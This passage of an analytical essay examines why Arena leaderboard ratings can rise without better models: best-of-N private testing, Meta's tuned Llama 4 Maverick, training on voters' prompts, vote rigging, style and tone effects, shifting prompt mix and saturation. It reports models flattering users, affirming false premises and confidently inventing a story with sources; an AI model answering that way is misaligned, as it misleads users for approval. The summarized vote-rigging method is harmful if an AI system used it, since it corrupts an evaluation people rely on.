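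Claude Fable 5 joined the text leaderboard on 10 June 2026. *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards* (Montti, 2026) reported on 1 July that the model was available worldwide again, with a new classifier that might flag harmless requests by mistake. People were therefore voting on a somewhat different product under the same name. On 12 July, Arena recalculated Fable 5's scores for code, images, documents and search from votes cast on or after 1 July, but did not list the text leaderboard among those recalculated.

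Fable 5's text rating fell only slightly. IT之家's July digest reports a drop from 1,509 points to 1,505 in the week to 12 July, with an error margin of 8. The rating was 1,507 in early September and 1,504 in late November. With margins of this size, a 5-point decline over nearly five months is no evidence that the model got worse.

The result in the text leaderboard's coding category is less clear. Fable 5 fell 17 points there in that one July week, from 1,563 to 1,546, and lost first place. A classifier that blocked harmless programming requests could have caused the drop. But the new rating was based on only 2,036 votes and had an error margin of 14 points, and Fable 5 gained 31 points in mathematics the same week, so chance may explain much of both changes.

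Other models' scores over the same period are a useful check. The standard version of Claude Opus 4.7 had 1,494 points in July, September and November, and Opus 4.6 went from 1,498 to 1,496, so the text scale was fairly steady in those months. If Fable 5 had dropped 30 points while these two barely changed, the suspicion would have been reasonable.

### A jump that held up

Some jumps are too large to be noise. Arena runs a separate leaderboard for building websites, with its own scale. In early September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra entered it with 1,797 points, plus or minus 24, from only 1,199 votes. The previous leader, Claude Opus 5, had 1,688, plus or minus 8. The gap of 109 points, with a combined margin of about 25, corresponds to winning about 65 percent of direct votes between the two. Claude Fable 5.1 entered the same week, 74 points above the old best, so the top score would have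 jumped even without OpenAI's model.

By 22 November, Astra had 9,391 votes and its rating had fallen to 1,764. Part of that fall was a drift in the scale, since Kimi K3 lost 15 points over the same period and one version of Qwen 3.8 lost 12, though another version stayed level. Astra's lead over these three older models shrank from 111 to 127 points in September to 90 to 105 in November. The jump was real, but the first rating overstated it by about a quarter.

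We should expect this kind of shrinkage. Of the many models that enter the leaderboards, those that make headlines tend to be the ones that were lucky in their early votes. As more votes come in, the luck averages out and their ratings fall back towards their usual level. A forecaster who records each model's rating in its first week will therefore tend to overestimate the biggest jumps.

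## Selection and gaming: how a rating can rise without a better model

Models that make headlines tend to have been lucky in their early votes. A company can take advantage of this luck by testing N versions of a model in private and releasing the one with the highest rating, without having to publish the other scores. This is called best-of-N selection. Companies can also tune a model to the tastes of Arena's voters, and outsiders can try to rig the votes. Any of these can raise a rating by more than the model has improved.

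### The best of ten

Suppose a company enters ten identical copies of a model under different codenames. Each rating has a standard error of 5 points, or a 95 percent margin of about 10, the same margin Gemini 4 Carbon had in November 2026. The ten ratings follow a bell curve around the model's true rating, and the company keeps the highest.

If F(x) is the chance that one rating falls below x, the chance that all ten do is F(x)^10. This reaches 50 percent when F(x) is 0.933, so on a bell curve the median of the highest rating is 1.50 standard deviations above the mean. Its average is slightly higher, at 1.54. With a standard error of 5 points, the winning copy will on average look about 8 points better than it is.

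Companies have little reason to test identical copies, though. Their versions may differ in training data or tone, so some would win more votes than others no matter how long the voting continued. If the true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of ten versions is about 31 points above the average, even without any luck in the voting.

| Versions tested | Lead of the best over the average, in standard deviations | Identical copies, standard error 5 | True ratings with a standard deviation of 20 |
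|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 points | 11 points |
| 5 | 1.16 | 6 points | 23 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 points | 31 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 points | 40 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 13 points | 50 points |

Usually the top-scoring version leads through both luck and real differences between versions. If the true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points and the measurement errors have one of 5, the measured ratings have a standard deviation of √(20² + 5²), or 20.6 points, and the best of ten versions scores about 32 points above average. Luck accounts for 5²/(20² + 5²), or 6 percent, of that lead, which is about 2 points. Those 2 points fade as new votes come in, but the other 30 remain because voters prefer the chosen version to the others.

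Even a lasting gain in votes may have little to do with the abilities that matter for takeoff. Suppose the correlation between true rating and skill at AI research is 0.3 among the ten versions. The version with the highest true rating will then be, on average, only 0.46 standard deviations (0.3 × 1.54) better at research than the average version. If the correlation is zero, choosing that version will improve research skill no more, on average, than choosing at random, but the rating will still rise by 31 points.

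### Twenty-seven codenames

*The Leaderboard Illusion*, by Singh and colleagues, analyzes 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose own models compete on Arena.

Arena leaves private tests out of the data it releases, so the researchers collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked both models in each battle who they were. This did not affect the rankings, because Arena discards votes when a model reveals its identity. They traced 64 private models to ten organizations and could not identify another 14. Meta had 27, all in the run-up to the Llama 4 release. Google had ten, Amazon had seven, and academic labs had none. Meta had 16 more on Arena's separate leaderboard for questions about images. The counts are approximate, since a model can be wrong about who made it.

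Most of Meta's versions answered the question in a few words, but one, codenamed "spider", replied "A refreshingly direct question!" and then described its makers at length.

The researchers also tried private testing themselves. In March 2025 they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B, without telling Arena they were identical. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Each rating had a margin of error of about 21 points, so chance easily explains the gap. Arena made the same point in its reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. But that doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that saw both scores could still publish only the higher one.

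They then entered two versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. The 38-point gap is slightly larger than the combined margin of about 34, so the two versions probably did differ in how many votes they could win. Publishing the higher score instead of picking a version at random would have raised the published score by 19 points on average.

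Selection could also explain some of the rapid changes at the top. Google took first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI took it on the 20th, and Google won it back with a new version on the 21st. Singh and colleagues think it unlikely that one company could take first place twice in a week without testing several versions in parallel.

### How large is the effect?

*The Leaderboard Illusion* gives two different results for its simulation of best-of-N selection. A summary of the findings gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions, but the full description and the appendix both give about 50 points from 20 versions, so the larger figure may be left over from an earlier draft. The larger gain would require the versions' ratings to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, compared with 27 for the smaller one.

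Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. By its own analysis, private testing adds only around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and this gain shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

That estimate covers only luck, and the two sides nearly agree on how much luck adds. Singh and colleagues calculate a gain of 17.7 points for 50 identical versions with 3,000 votes each, using the formula σ√(2 ln N), where σ is the standard error of 6.34 points and N is the number of versions. The formula somewhat overestimates the gain, and the exact answer is about 14 points.

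They disagree much more about versions that truly differ. If the true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, testing 50 versions adds about 56 points by the same formula, or 47 by the exact calculation, and nearly all of this gain persists. Arena regards a lasting gain as legitimate because it thinks any sizable boost has to come from "substantial model improvements", and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. This defense is reasonable for someone choosing a chatbot, but a forecaster needs to know what has improved. A few weeks before Arena's reply, Meta had provided an example of how misleading a high rating can be.

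### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released two Llama 4 models on the weekend of 5 April 2025. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reported that the mid-size one, Maverick, quickly took second place on Arena. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked higher, so Meta's rank jumped but the frontier did not move. Meta's press release emphasized Maverick's rating of 1,417, according to *Meta caught whitewashing AI benchmarks* (Buchmann, 2025).

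Meta earned this rating with "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a version that nobody could download. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* explained that Meta had optimized this version for conversation. Arena's rules did not specifically forbid customized versions, and the name included the word "Experimental". But heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* pointed out that Meta had not made clear that the result did not apply to the freely available model.

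Arena responded within days, in a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced. It released more than 2,000 of the battles so that people could compare the answers. It said that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers" and that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized for human preference. Arena promised to update its policies and add the public version to the leaderboard.

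The public version of Maverick ranked 32nd, according to an 11 April post quoted in Tech Edt's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Most of the models above it had been available for some time.

The fall from second to 32nd doesn't show how many points the tuning added, or separate the effect of tuning from that of selection, since Meta had tested 27 versions beforehand. Arena's adjustment for length and formatting would have hinted only mildly at the problem. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* reported that the experimental version dropped from second to fifth with this style control on.

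This case is hard to reconcile with Arena's claim that lasting gains come from better models. The experimental Maverick won more votes, and many people might have enjoyed using it if Meta had released it. But the model Meta released was further behind Google's than the experimental version's second place suggested.

### Training on the voters' questions

A company that runs its own model on Arena receives every prompt that visitors send to that model, and it collects more prompts by entering more versions. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9 to 19.4 percent when it had three versions on the site instead of one. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has received 20.4 percent of all Arena data and Google 19.2 percent. On one day in January 2025, a private Google model codenamed "enigma" appeared in 52 of the 152 battles they sampled.

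These prompts are useful for training partly because some of them recur. Of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3 percent appeared again word for word in January.

To estimate how much this data helps, the researchers gave a small language model (7 billion parameters) three alternative courses of extra training, all of the same length. Arena data made up 0, 30 or 70 percent of the material, and the rest was Cohere's own mixture of exercises in following instructions, mathematics, programming and several languages.

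The researchers then tested each version on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena's users. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, and chose the better of the two. The researchers also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects.

| Share of Arena data in the training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
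|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

If GPT-4o's choices counted as Arena votes, the improvement from 23.5 to 49.9 percent would equal a gain of about 204 rating points. Arena fairly objected that nobody had measured such a gain on the leaderboard itself, since ArenaHard is a static test with no human voters. The experiment also started with none of this data in the model's extra training, and about three-quarters of the 204 points came from raising the data's share to 30 percent. A large company that already trains its models on enormous numbers of conversations would probably gain much less.

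The experiment shows that a model can get much better at the kind of question Arena's visitors ask without improving on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge. Singh and colleagues take the flat MMLU scores as a sign of overfitting, which means that a model has learned the peculiarities of one test instead of becoming better in general. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because a short course of training on conversations mainly changes how a model answers and has less effect on what it knows. MMLU scores would probably have stayed flat even if the model had become a more helpful assistant.

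### What Arena changed

In its reply to the audit, Arena said its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024. Under that policy, any company may enter as many versions as the site has room for, and Arena publishes results only for models the public can use. Arena said large companies test more versions because they develop more models. It added that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, more than xAI or OpenAI had tested.

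Much of this dispute was about fairness between companies, which hardly matters for judging the pace of AI. Even if every lab could test 27 versions and publish only the best, so that none had an advantage, the top ratings would still be inflated.

Arena also offered to mark the winner's score as "provisional" when a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel. The label would stay until Arena had collected another 2,000 votes after release. Under a broader rule announced on 18 September 2025, Arena now marks a score as "preliminary" whenever a model was tested anonymously and then released, and removes the tag once there are enough fresh votes.

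The tag addresses luck, and how well it works depends on how many votes Arena waits for. Suppose a model's rating is 11 points too high after 3,000 private votes, and Arena keeps those votes. After another 2,000 votes from the public, the early luck still adds 6.6 points, because the private votes make up three-fifths of the total. After 45,000 total votes, the excess is less than a point.

Collecting more fresh votes doesn't remove the advantage of having picked the version that voters truly like best. The tag also doesn't show how many versions a company tried or how the others scored, so a forecaster can't tell whether a 30-point lead came from a company's only attempt or from the best of 27. Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to set a public limit of perhaps three versions per company at a time. With that information,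 a forecaster could estimate the effect of selection and subtract it.

Arena's filter for repeated prompts partly addresses the concern about training data. It limits the number of votes kept on the most common prompts, so a company gains less by preparing answers to them. But a company can still benefit from training on the general kind of question that visitors ask.

### Arena's customers

Arena sells detailed evaluations to AI labs, which gives it a commercial interest in helping them understand its voters. This revenue more than tripled between December 2025 and June 2026, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). Customers pay for what they use, so it could fall quickly. Investors valued Arena at nearly $2 billion in January 2026.

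There is no evidence in these figures that Arena favors the companies that pay it. Doing so would also be a large risk for Arena, since labs pay for its evaluations partly because people trust the leaderboard.

Tuning is a more immediate concern. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, said the company competes "for the same dollar" as Mercor, Surge and Scale AI, which supply human feedback for refining models in the later stages of training. If labs also use Arena's analyses to refine their models, they are paying to learn what its voters like. The models may become better products as a result, but their ratings will rise partly because the labs have studied the voters.

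### Rigged votes

People can rig a rating without changing the model. Arena hides the models' names, but their answers have recognizable patterns, and a program can learn to guess which model wrote an answer. Someone who knows which model is which can vote for a favorite regardless of quality.

In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) simulated vote rigging on a copy of about 1.7 million past votes to avoid disturbing the real leaderboard. An attacker who votes only when the model being promoted appears progresses slowly, because any one model takes part in about 1 percent of battles. According to Min, Pang and colleagues, *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated that rising one place this way takes more than 10,000 votes for a low-ranked model and more than 20,000 for a high-ranked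 one.

Because Arena fits all the ratings together, votes in battles between other models can also raise a favored model's rating. By exploiting this, Min and colleagues could raise a model's rank with only hundreds of votes.

They warned Arena in September 2024. Arena discards votes when a conversation reveals a model's identity, checks for bots, limits the votes from a single internet address and tries to detect malicious users. In September 2025 it added a filter that removes votes from people whose voting patterns are statistically abnormal. Min and colleagues tested several defenses and concluded that stronger ones were still needed.

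Companies and traders have strong motives to game the ratings. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, noted that investors were using Arena scores to judge billions of dollars of investment. Traders on prediction markets can also make money from a change of one or two points at the top. Companies are in an especially good position to cheat because Arena tells them the codenames of their own test models, as Singh and colleagues observe.

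Still, the simulations measured changes in rank, and a model may need only a few extra points to move up. Rigging is therefore a better explanation for a narrow first place than for a 40-point lead. An attacker would need many more votes to create a lead that size and maintain it as ordinary votes accumulated, and those extra votes would give Arena's filters more to detect.

### Can gaming look like acceleration?

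Best-of-N selection can produce a jump, but it does not explain well a trend that stays steep. If the versions' true ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, a company that starts testing ten versions instead of one gets a one-time gain of 31 points. Going from 10 versions to 100 adds only 19 more, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds 15. Even the step from 10 versions to 100 equals less than three months of progress at the 7.5 points a month implied by Stanford HAI's latest figures.

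Tuning is harder to rule out, because companies can put more effort into it every year. In a hypothetical example, models truly improve by 6 points a month. Tuning adds another point a month in the first year and 4 points a month in the second, as companies learn more about what voters like. The top rating therefore rises by 7 points a month in the first year and 10 in the second, which looks like acceleration. In the third year the companies run out of new ways to please voters, and the rise slows to 6 points a month. Observers would then report a slowdown, although the models improved at the same rate throughout.

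Comparing the newest models with one another would not reveal this. If all the companies tune equally hard, the gaps between their current models stay the same while their lead over older models grows. A claim of acceleration depends on that lead, so a useful check is whether new models have pulled ahead just as quickly on tests that companies could not prepare for.

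## Style and subject mix: what voters respond to and what they ask

Arena's voters tend to prefer long answers, and a company can notice this with little data. Voters also like headings, bullet points and bold text, which a model can adopt without getting any more questions right. Ratings also depend on what people ask. If visitors start asking more programming questions, models that are good at programming will rise even though no model has changed. Anyone who takes a jump as a sign of better answers has to rule out changes in style and in the mix of questions.

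### How style control works

In the summer of 2024, Arena's users wondered why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked so high and Anthropic's Claude models so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) attributed much of this to style and introduced style control, an adjustment that Arena still uses.

The ordinary Bradley-Terry model predicts each vote from the difference between two ratings. Style control adds four more differences, in the length of the answers and in how many lists, headings and pieces of bold text they contain. It measures each one as a proportion:

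(A - B)/(A + B)

For length, A and B are the numbers of tokens (the words and word fragments that models produce) in the two answers. A gap of 20 tokens counts as a 2 percent difference between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but a 33 percent difference between answers of 20 and 40. LMSYS then normalizes the four measures so that their effects are comparable. If "normalizes" has its usual statistical meaning, one unit is one standard deviation, or a typical difference between two answers on the site.

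The prediction for a vote becomes

log-odds that A wins = (R_A - R_B)/174 + a × length + b × lists + c × headings + d × bold

where dividing by 174 converts rating points into log-odds. The calculation finds the ratings and the four coefficients a, b, c and d together, again by making the actual votes as likely as possible. Each rating then estimates how the model would do against rivals whose answers had the same length and formatting as its own.

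The calculation can separate the effect of length from a model's quality because the length of a model's answers varies from battle to battle. If a model wins 60 percent of the time when its answer is longer than its opponent's and 48 percent when it is shorter, length seems to affect votes regardless of which model is writing.

LMSYS ran the calculation with all four features, with formatting alone and with length alone.

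| Features included | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If one unit is a standard deviation, the length coefficient of 0.249 is worth 43 rating points, slightly more than the 40-point lead that made headlines for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A model whose answers were typically one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival's would win about 56 percent of the votes. The same difference in lists is worth only about 5 points, in headings 4 and in bold text 3.

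The coefficient for lists is more than three times as large when the calculation leaves out length. Long answers usually contain more lists, so the calculation attributes the effect of length to lists. Any unmeasured feature can distort the results in the same way. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that reasons step by step, which makes it longer and also more likely to be right. The calculation then attributes some of the effect of being right to length, and style control removes that part from the model's score. LMSYS hoped to run randomized trials because records of past votes cannot separate the two effects.

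The adjustment lowered Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o mini from 6th to 11th. It raised Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 6th to 4th, and Sonnet tied for first on hard prompts. When many models have similar scores, twelve places may amount to fairly few points. A version of GPT-4o stayed first under every form of the adjustment, so style had changed the order of the models below it but not which model led.

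Length had the largest coefficient, but formatting mattered more for at least one model. Adjusting for length alone lifted Claude 3 Opus only to 14th, while adjusting for formatting alone lifted it to 8th, presumably because it wrote in plain paragraphs.

### From an option to the default

Style control was still optional in early April 2025, when the experimental Llama 4 Maverick ranked second without it and fifth with it. By late August it was the norm. On 26 August Arena announced an exception for its search leaderboard, where models search the web before answering. Style had different effects there than in ordinary chat, so Arena would use the plain Bradley-Terry model by default while it studied those effects.

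The text leaderboard probably switched between those dates. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* says the changelog has covered all changes of method since July 2025. The changelog has no entry for the switch, which suggests that Arena made it before then.

This matters for any chart that spans 2025. Stanford HAI's top ratings of 1,405 in February 2025 and 1,503 in March 2026 fall on either side of the switch. If both came from the default leaderboard of the day, some of the 98-point rise may be due to the new method, or the new method may have hidden part of a larger rise. Finding out would require refitting both periods in the same way.

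LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, which covers April to July 2025, found that the style coefficients had been fairly stable over time. Without style control, a steady taste for length or other features of style would make the top rating rise faster only if companies kept widening the difference in style between new models and old ones.

### Tone, flattery and confident mistakes

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* described an attempt to adjust for an answer's tone as well as its length and formatting. Tone is harder to count, so a Google model labelled it on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. The calculation included these labels and the number of emoji.

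Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time and negative ones 78 percent. Neutral answers lost to every tone except negative. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54 percent of the time, which Arena attributed to visitors who ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. When the adjustment included tone, Grok-3 and the experimental Maverick dropped, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose.

The 64 percent probably exaggerates the effect of cheerfulness. Arena's researchers had noticed that recent models were more expressive than older ones, so a cheerful answer often came from a newer and better model. In the regression, which controls for which model is answering, the gap between the coefficients for very positive and neutral tone is 0.054, less than a quarter of the 0.238 for length, and emoji had almost no effect.

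Sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, is harder to adjust for because it depends on what the person already believes. The Google model that labelled tone was instructed to ignore the visitor's messages, so its labels don't account for this. Suppose a visitor writes that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon and asks why. One model politely explains why, and the other politely corrects the mistake. If the visitor votes for the first model, its rating goes up, and because the two answers can have the same length, layout and tone, these adjustments would not correct for it.

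Confident mistakes cause a similar problem. In one sample conversation in LMArena's post, a visitor asks which actor had a Doberman called Kirk. The model's reply includes the line "A very specific and delightful question!", names James Dean, and gives a touching story about Dean and the dog, with a list of sources. The dog's name suggests William Shatner instead, who played Captain Kirk in *Star Trek* more than a decade after Dean died. LMArena used the reply to illustrate a very positive tone. Its example of a very negative tone is a blunt but correct reply to the question of when Egypt was moved across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time.

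In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested whether judges penalize mistakes. They created a set of deliberately flawed answers and had crowd workers, experts and language models compare them. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes.

This is better evidence than a record of votes because the researchers introduced the flaws themselves and did not have to guess what the judges were responding to. But it does not measure how often Arena's voters make the same mistake. Unlike the judges in the experiment, Arena's visitors ask their own questions. Some know the subject well or can run the code they asked for. Others are the easiest to fool because they ask about things they don't know.

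Even voters who catch many errors can rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one. Suppose model A gets 80 percent of questions right and model B gets 60 percent right, independently. On 44 percent of questions, exactly one of them is right. If voters always noticed this and voted for the correct answer, and preferred B's warmer style 60 percent of the time on the other questions, A would win 54 percent of all votes and lead by 31 rating points. If they noticed only half the time and otherwise favored B's style at the same rate, A would win 47 percent, and B would lead by about 20 rating points despite making twice as many mistakes.

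### When the adjustment removes too much

The data supplier Scale AI launched a rival vote-based leaderboard, SEAL Showdown, in September 2025. Users chat with a model of their choice, and the site occasionally offers them a second model's answer for comparison. According to Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), answers 2,000 tokens shorter than the alternative won 20 percent of the time, and answers 2,000 tokens longer won 67 percent. Google's wordy Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first before the adjustment for style and fourth after it.

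Scale AI also adjusts for the time an answer takes to load. Showdown's users tended to prefer the slower answer. Scale AI suspects that users take the delay as a sign of deeper thought, but says there may be another explanation.

This adjustment greatly affects models that reason at length before they answer. Showdown lists several Claude models twice, with and without this "thinking". Before any adjustment, the two versions of Claude Opus 4.1 tied for second place. Adjusting for loading time alone moved the ordinary version to fourth and the thinking version to seventh. In the full ranking, the ordinary version has 1,094 points and the thinking version 1,067.

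Adjusting for the wait is right if the wait merely impresses voters. But if models take longer because they are thinking, and the thinking improves their answers, the adjustment removes part of a real improvement. A forecaster would want to count that improvement, because longer reasoning is one of the main ways models have improved since 2024.

Padding can therefore raise a model's unadjusted rating, and the adjustment can remove gains that came from thoroughness. The two ratings are most useful together. If a jump is about the same size in both, length and layout are probably not the main cause, although flattery could be. If most of the jump disappears with the adjustment, someone needs to read the answers to find out what the extra length contains.

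### Isn't good style part of being useful?

Subtracting the effect of style from a model's score may seem wrong, because clear writing and a pleasant manner are part of what makes an answer good. LMSYS accepted that people care about an answer's style as well as its content. Arena lists tone, formatting and "emotional resonance" alongside helpfulness as components of preference.

This objection is right for someone choosing a chatbot to use every day. A correct explanation that nobody can follow is of little use, and good headings save readers time, so that person has good reason to look at the unadjusted rating.

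The objection is weaker when the question is takeoff. Davidson estimates a much shorter takeoff once AI can do part of the work of improving AI. That work succeeds if the code runs and the experiments give correct results. Clear writing helps a little because researchers have to read an AI agent's reports, but charm does not speed up the training of the next model.

Style matters more under Christiano's definition, which is about economic output. People use products they enjoy, so a friendlier model might spread faster and add more to output. But answers can only get so much clearer or friendlier, so better style might bring a one-time increase in AI use, which is much less than it would take to double the economy in a year.

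### When the questions change

Suppose a model wins 70 percent of the votes against a particular rival on programming questions and 50 percent on everything else. If programming makes up 20 percent of prompts, the model wins 54 percent of all votes (0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 50), which is a lead of 28 rating points. If programming grows to 30 percent of prompts and neither model changes, it wins 56 percent and leads by 42. The extra 14 points equal nearly two months of progress at the pace implied by Stanford HAI's latest figures.

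By LMArena's count, about 26 percent of Arena's prompts in mid-2025 involved programming, 12 percent creative writing and 7 percent mathematics. On Showdown, 12.4 percent involved programming. The two sites define their categories differently, but if the figures are comparable, the same pair of models would be 36 points apart on Arena and 17 on Showdown.

Arena's prompt mix also changes over time. By mid-2025, the shares of programming and of "hard" prompts had grown, while those of mathematics, creative writing and prompts that test whether a model follows instructions had shrunk. Some of the apparent change occurred because Arena, which uses a language model to sort prompts into categories, had switched to a more accurate classifier.

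In tests on the same prompts, the old sorter put about 157 prompts in the instruction-following category for every 100 that belonged there, while the new one put in about 79. Switching sorters would therefore have halved the category even if visitors had kept asking the same things. By the same calculation, the new sorter would find about 20 percent more hard prompts in an unchanged set, so part of the apparent growth in hard prompts may also come from the switch.

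The design of the website can also change what voters are judging. Since May 2025, visitors have been able to continue a conversation after voting. The site draws two new models, and both see the winning answer from the previous round. About 30 percent of the votes in LMArena's data came from these later rounds. Google's Gemini models did worse in them than in first rounds, and counting them lowered the rating of every Gemini model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better in later rounds. Gemini models held up better when the earlier answer came from another Gemini model, so they may have been at a disadvantage when they had to continue in somebody else's style. (The votes from ordinary chats that Arena added in May 2026 changed the mix again.)

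A popular new product can even change who votes. On 26 August 2025, Arena added Google's image generator "nano-banana" to its image leaderboards. So many people came to make pictures that some requested them from models that could only write text. On 2 September, Arena filtered these requests out of its leaderboard for questions about images, and on 8 September it filtered them out of the text leaderboard. Until then, some votes on those leaderboards were choices between two responses that had both failed to produce a picture.

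Statisticians face a similar problem when they measure inflation, since people buy different things every year, so they price a fixed basket of goods. A forecaster could do the same with Arena by calculating a model's win rate for each subject and combining the results with fixed weights. In the example above, with programming's weight fixed at 20 percent, the model's win rate would stay at 54 percent regardless of how many programming questions visitors asked.

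A simpler check is to compare Arena's separate rankings for each category. If a new model leads by 30 points in programming, mathematics and creative writing alike, a change in the mix of these subjects cannot explain its overall lead. LMArena's Prompt-to-Leaderboard tool goes further and ranks models for a single prompt. Comparisons between dates still require care because the categories change. In October 2025, Arena removed from the coding category prompts that only looked like code. It also applied the new rule to old votes, so coding ratings recorded before October do not match the recalculated history.

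A changing subject mix can make progress look faster for a while, but not indefinitely. If every question were about programming, the model in the example would lead its rival by 147 points, and the mix could not increase that lead any further.

### Kimi K3 on three leaderboards

Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. James (2026) reported in *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5* that it had beaten Anthropic's model at front-end development (building the part of a website that users see). The result came from Arena's leaderboard for building websites. Arena's text leaderboard has a separate coding category, made up of chat conversations about code. Kimi K3 did much worse there, as the following ratings from the second half of July show.

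| Ranking | Kimi K3's rating | Place | Distance from the nearest rival or the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-end development | 1,679 | 1st | 48 points ahead of second place |
| Text, all subjects | 1,486 | 9th | 21 points behind first place |
| Text, coding category | 1,529 | 10th | 24 points behind first place |

Kimi K3 would be expected to win about 57 percent of direct votes against the second-best model at front-end work, and about 47 percent against the best model for text. Its coding rating was still uncertain, with a margin of error of 22 points based on 798 votes. The front-end figures come from 中财网's *Kimi K3登顶前端开发榜 AI大模型竞争转向场景落地* (2026), and the others from IT之家's weekly digest.

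People drew different conclusions from these results. A financial research note that 中财网 summarized cited the front-end lead as evidence that Chinese developers had moved from catching up in model size to competing on practical applications. Stegmüller (2026), in *Kimi K3*, told German readers that the model led a front-end leaderboard but still trailed the best American models overall. Stegmüller's reading is safer because it separates the result in one subject from the general comparison.

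Kimi K3 did not keep its lead on the front-end leaderboard. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 joined on 27 July, and by early September Kimi K3 had fallen to fifth, according to IT之家. Over the same weeks, Kimi K3 rose from 10th to 6th in the coding category, though its 13-point gain could easily be chance. Readers could have concluded that Kimi K3 was falling behind or catching up, depending on which ranking they followed.

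Kimi K3 is also a useful yardstick for the pace of progress because it appears on both leaderboards. The best text model was 21 points ahead of it in July and 39 points ahead by 22 November, so the text frontier gained 18 points on it in about four months. In front-end development, Kimi K3 was itself the best model in July, and GPT-6 Astra was 105 points ahead of it by 22 November. The front-end frontier therefore gained at least 105 points in the same period, nearly six times as much as the text frontier.

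Some of that difference may come from the scales, since a 100-point gain on one leaderboard doesn't necessarily represent the same improvement as a 100-point gain on another. Voters may find it easier to agree on which of two websites is better than on which of two essays is, and that would spread the front-end ratings further apart. But it would be hard to explain a sixfold difference this way alone, so models probably did improve faster at building websites than at answering Arena's questions in general.

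### What a jump in one subject supports

A jump on a specialist leaderboard is evidence of progress in that specialty, and its relevance to takeoff depends on the subject. Image generation has little in common with the work of improving AI, so a sudden advance there may matter a great deal to illustrators without bringing automated research any closer.

Early ratings on the image leaderboards can also depend on who has voted so far. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 was added to these leaderboards on 21 April 2026, and two weeks later Arena updated its score to reflect what it called its "full user base". Different groups of users request different pictures, so the model's first rating may not have been representative of all users.

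Programming is more relevant, because AI research involves a lot of it. But a model can get much better at making attractive web pages without getting better at deciding which experiment to run or working out why a training run failed. A jump in front-end development scores supports a forecast that AI will soon build more of the world's websites. To support a forecast of faster AI research, we would also need separate evidence that front-end and research skills improve together.

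Takeoff in Davidson's sense, in which AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to 100 percent, also requires breadth. If web development made up, for example, 1 percent of those tasks, an AI that could suddenly do all of it would cover only one of the 80 percentage points. Similar jumps in many unrelated subjects at about the same time would be much stronger evidence of takeoff.

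The overall rating can also hide a jump on the questions that matter most. On Showdown, the thinking versions of Claude beat the ordinary versions on difficult prompts, but most prompts were no harder than high-school or undergraduate work, and the advantage barely showed in the ranking. If one question in ten were difficult, and a thinking model won 65 percent of votes on those and 50 percent on the rest, it would lead by 108 rating points on the difficult questions but only 10 overall.

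## Saturation: why ratings can flatten while models improve

When most voters ask easy questions, a leaderboard can reach saturation, meaning it no longer separates better models from worse ones. An exam is saturated in the same way when nearly everyone gets full marks.

Arena's ratings have no upper limit. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if every generation of models wins 64 percent of votes against the one before, the frontier gains 100 points per generation indefinitely. But Arena could run out of prompts on which voters can tell two answers apart.

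### A ceiling made of coin flips

Suppose voters always choose the better model on a share s of prompts and choose at random on the rest. The better model then wins every vote in the first group and half of the others:

win rate = s + (1 - s)/2 = 0.5 + s/2

The rating formula turns this into a gap of 400 × log10((1 + s)/(1 - s)) points.

| Share of prompts on which voters see the difference (s) | Better model's win rate | Rating gap |
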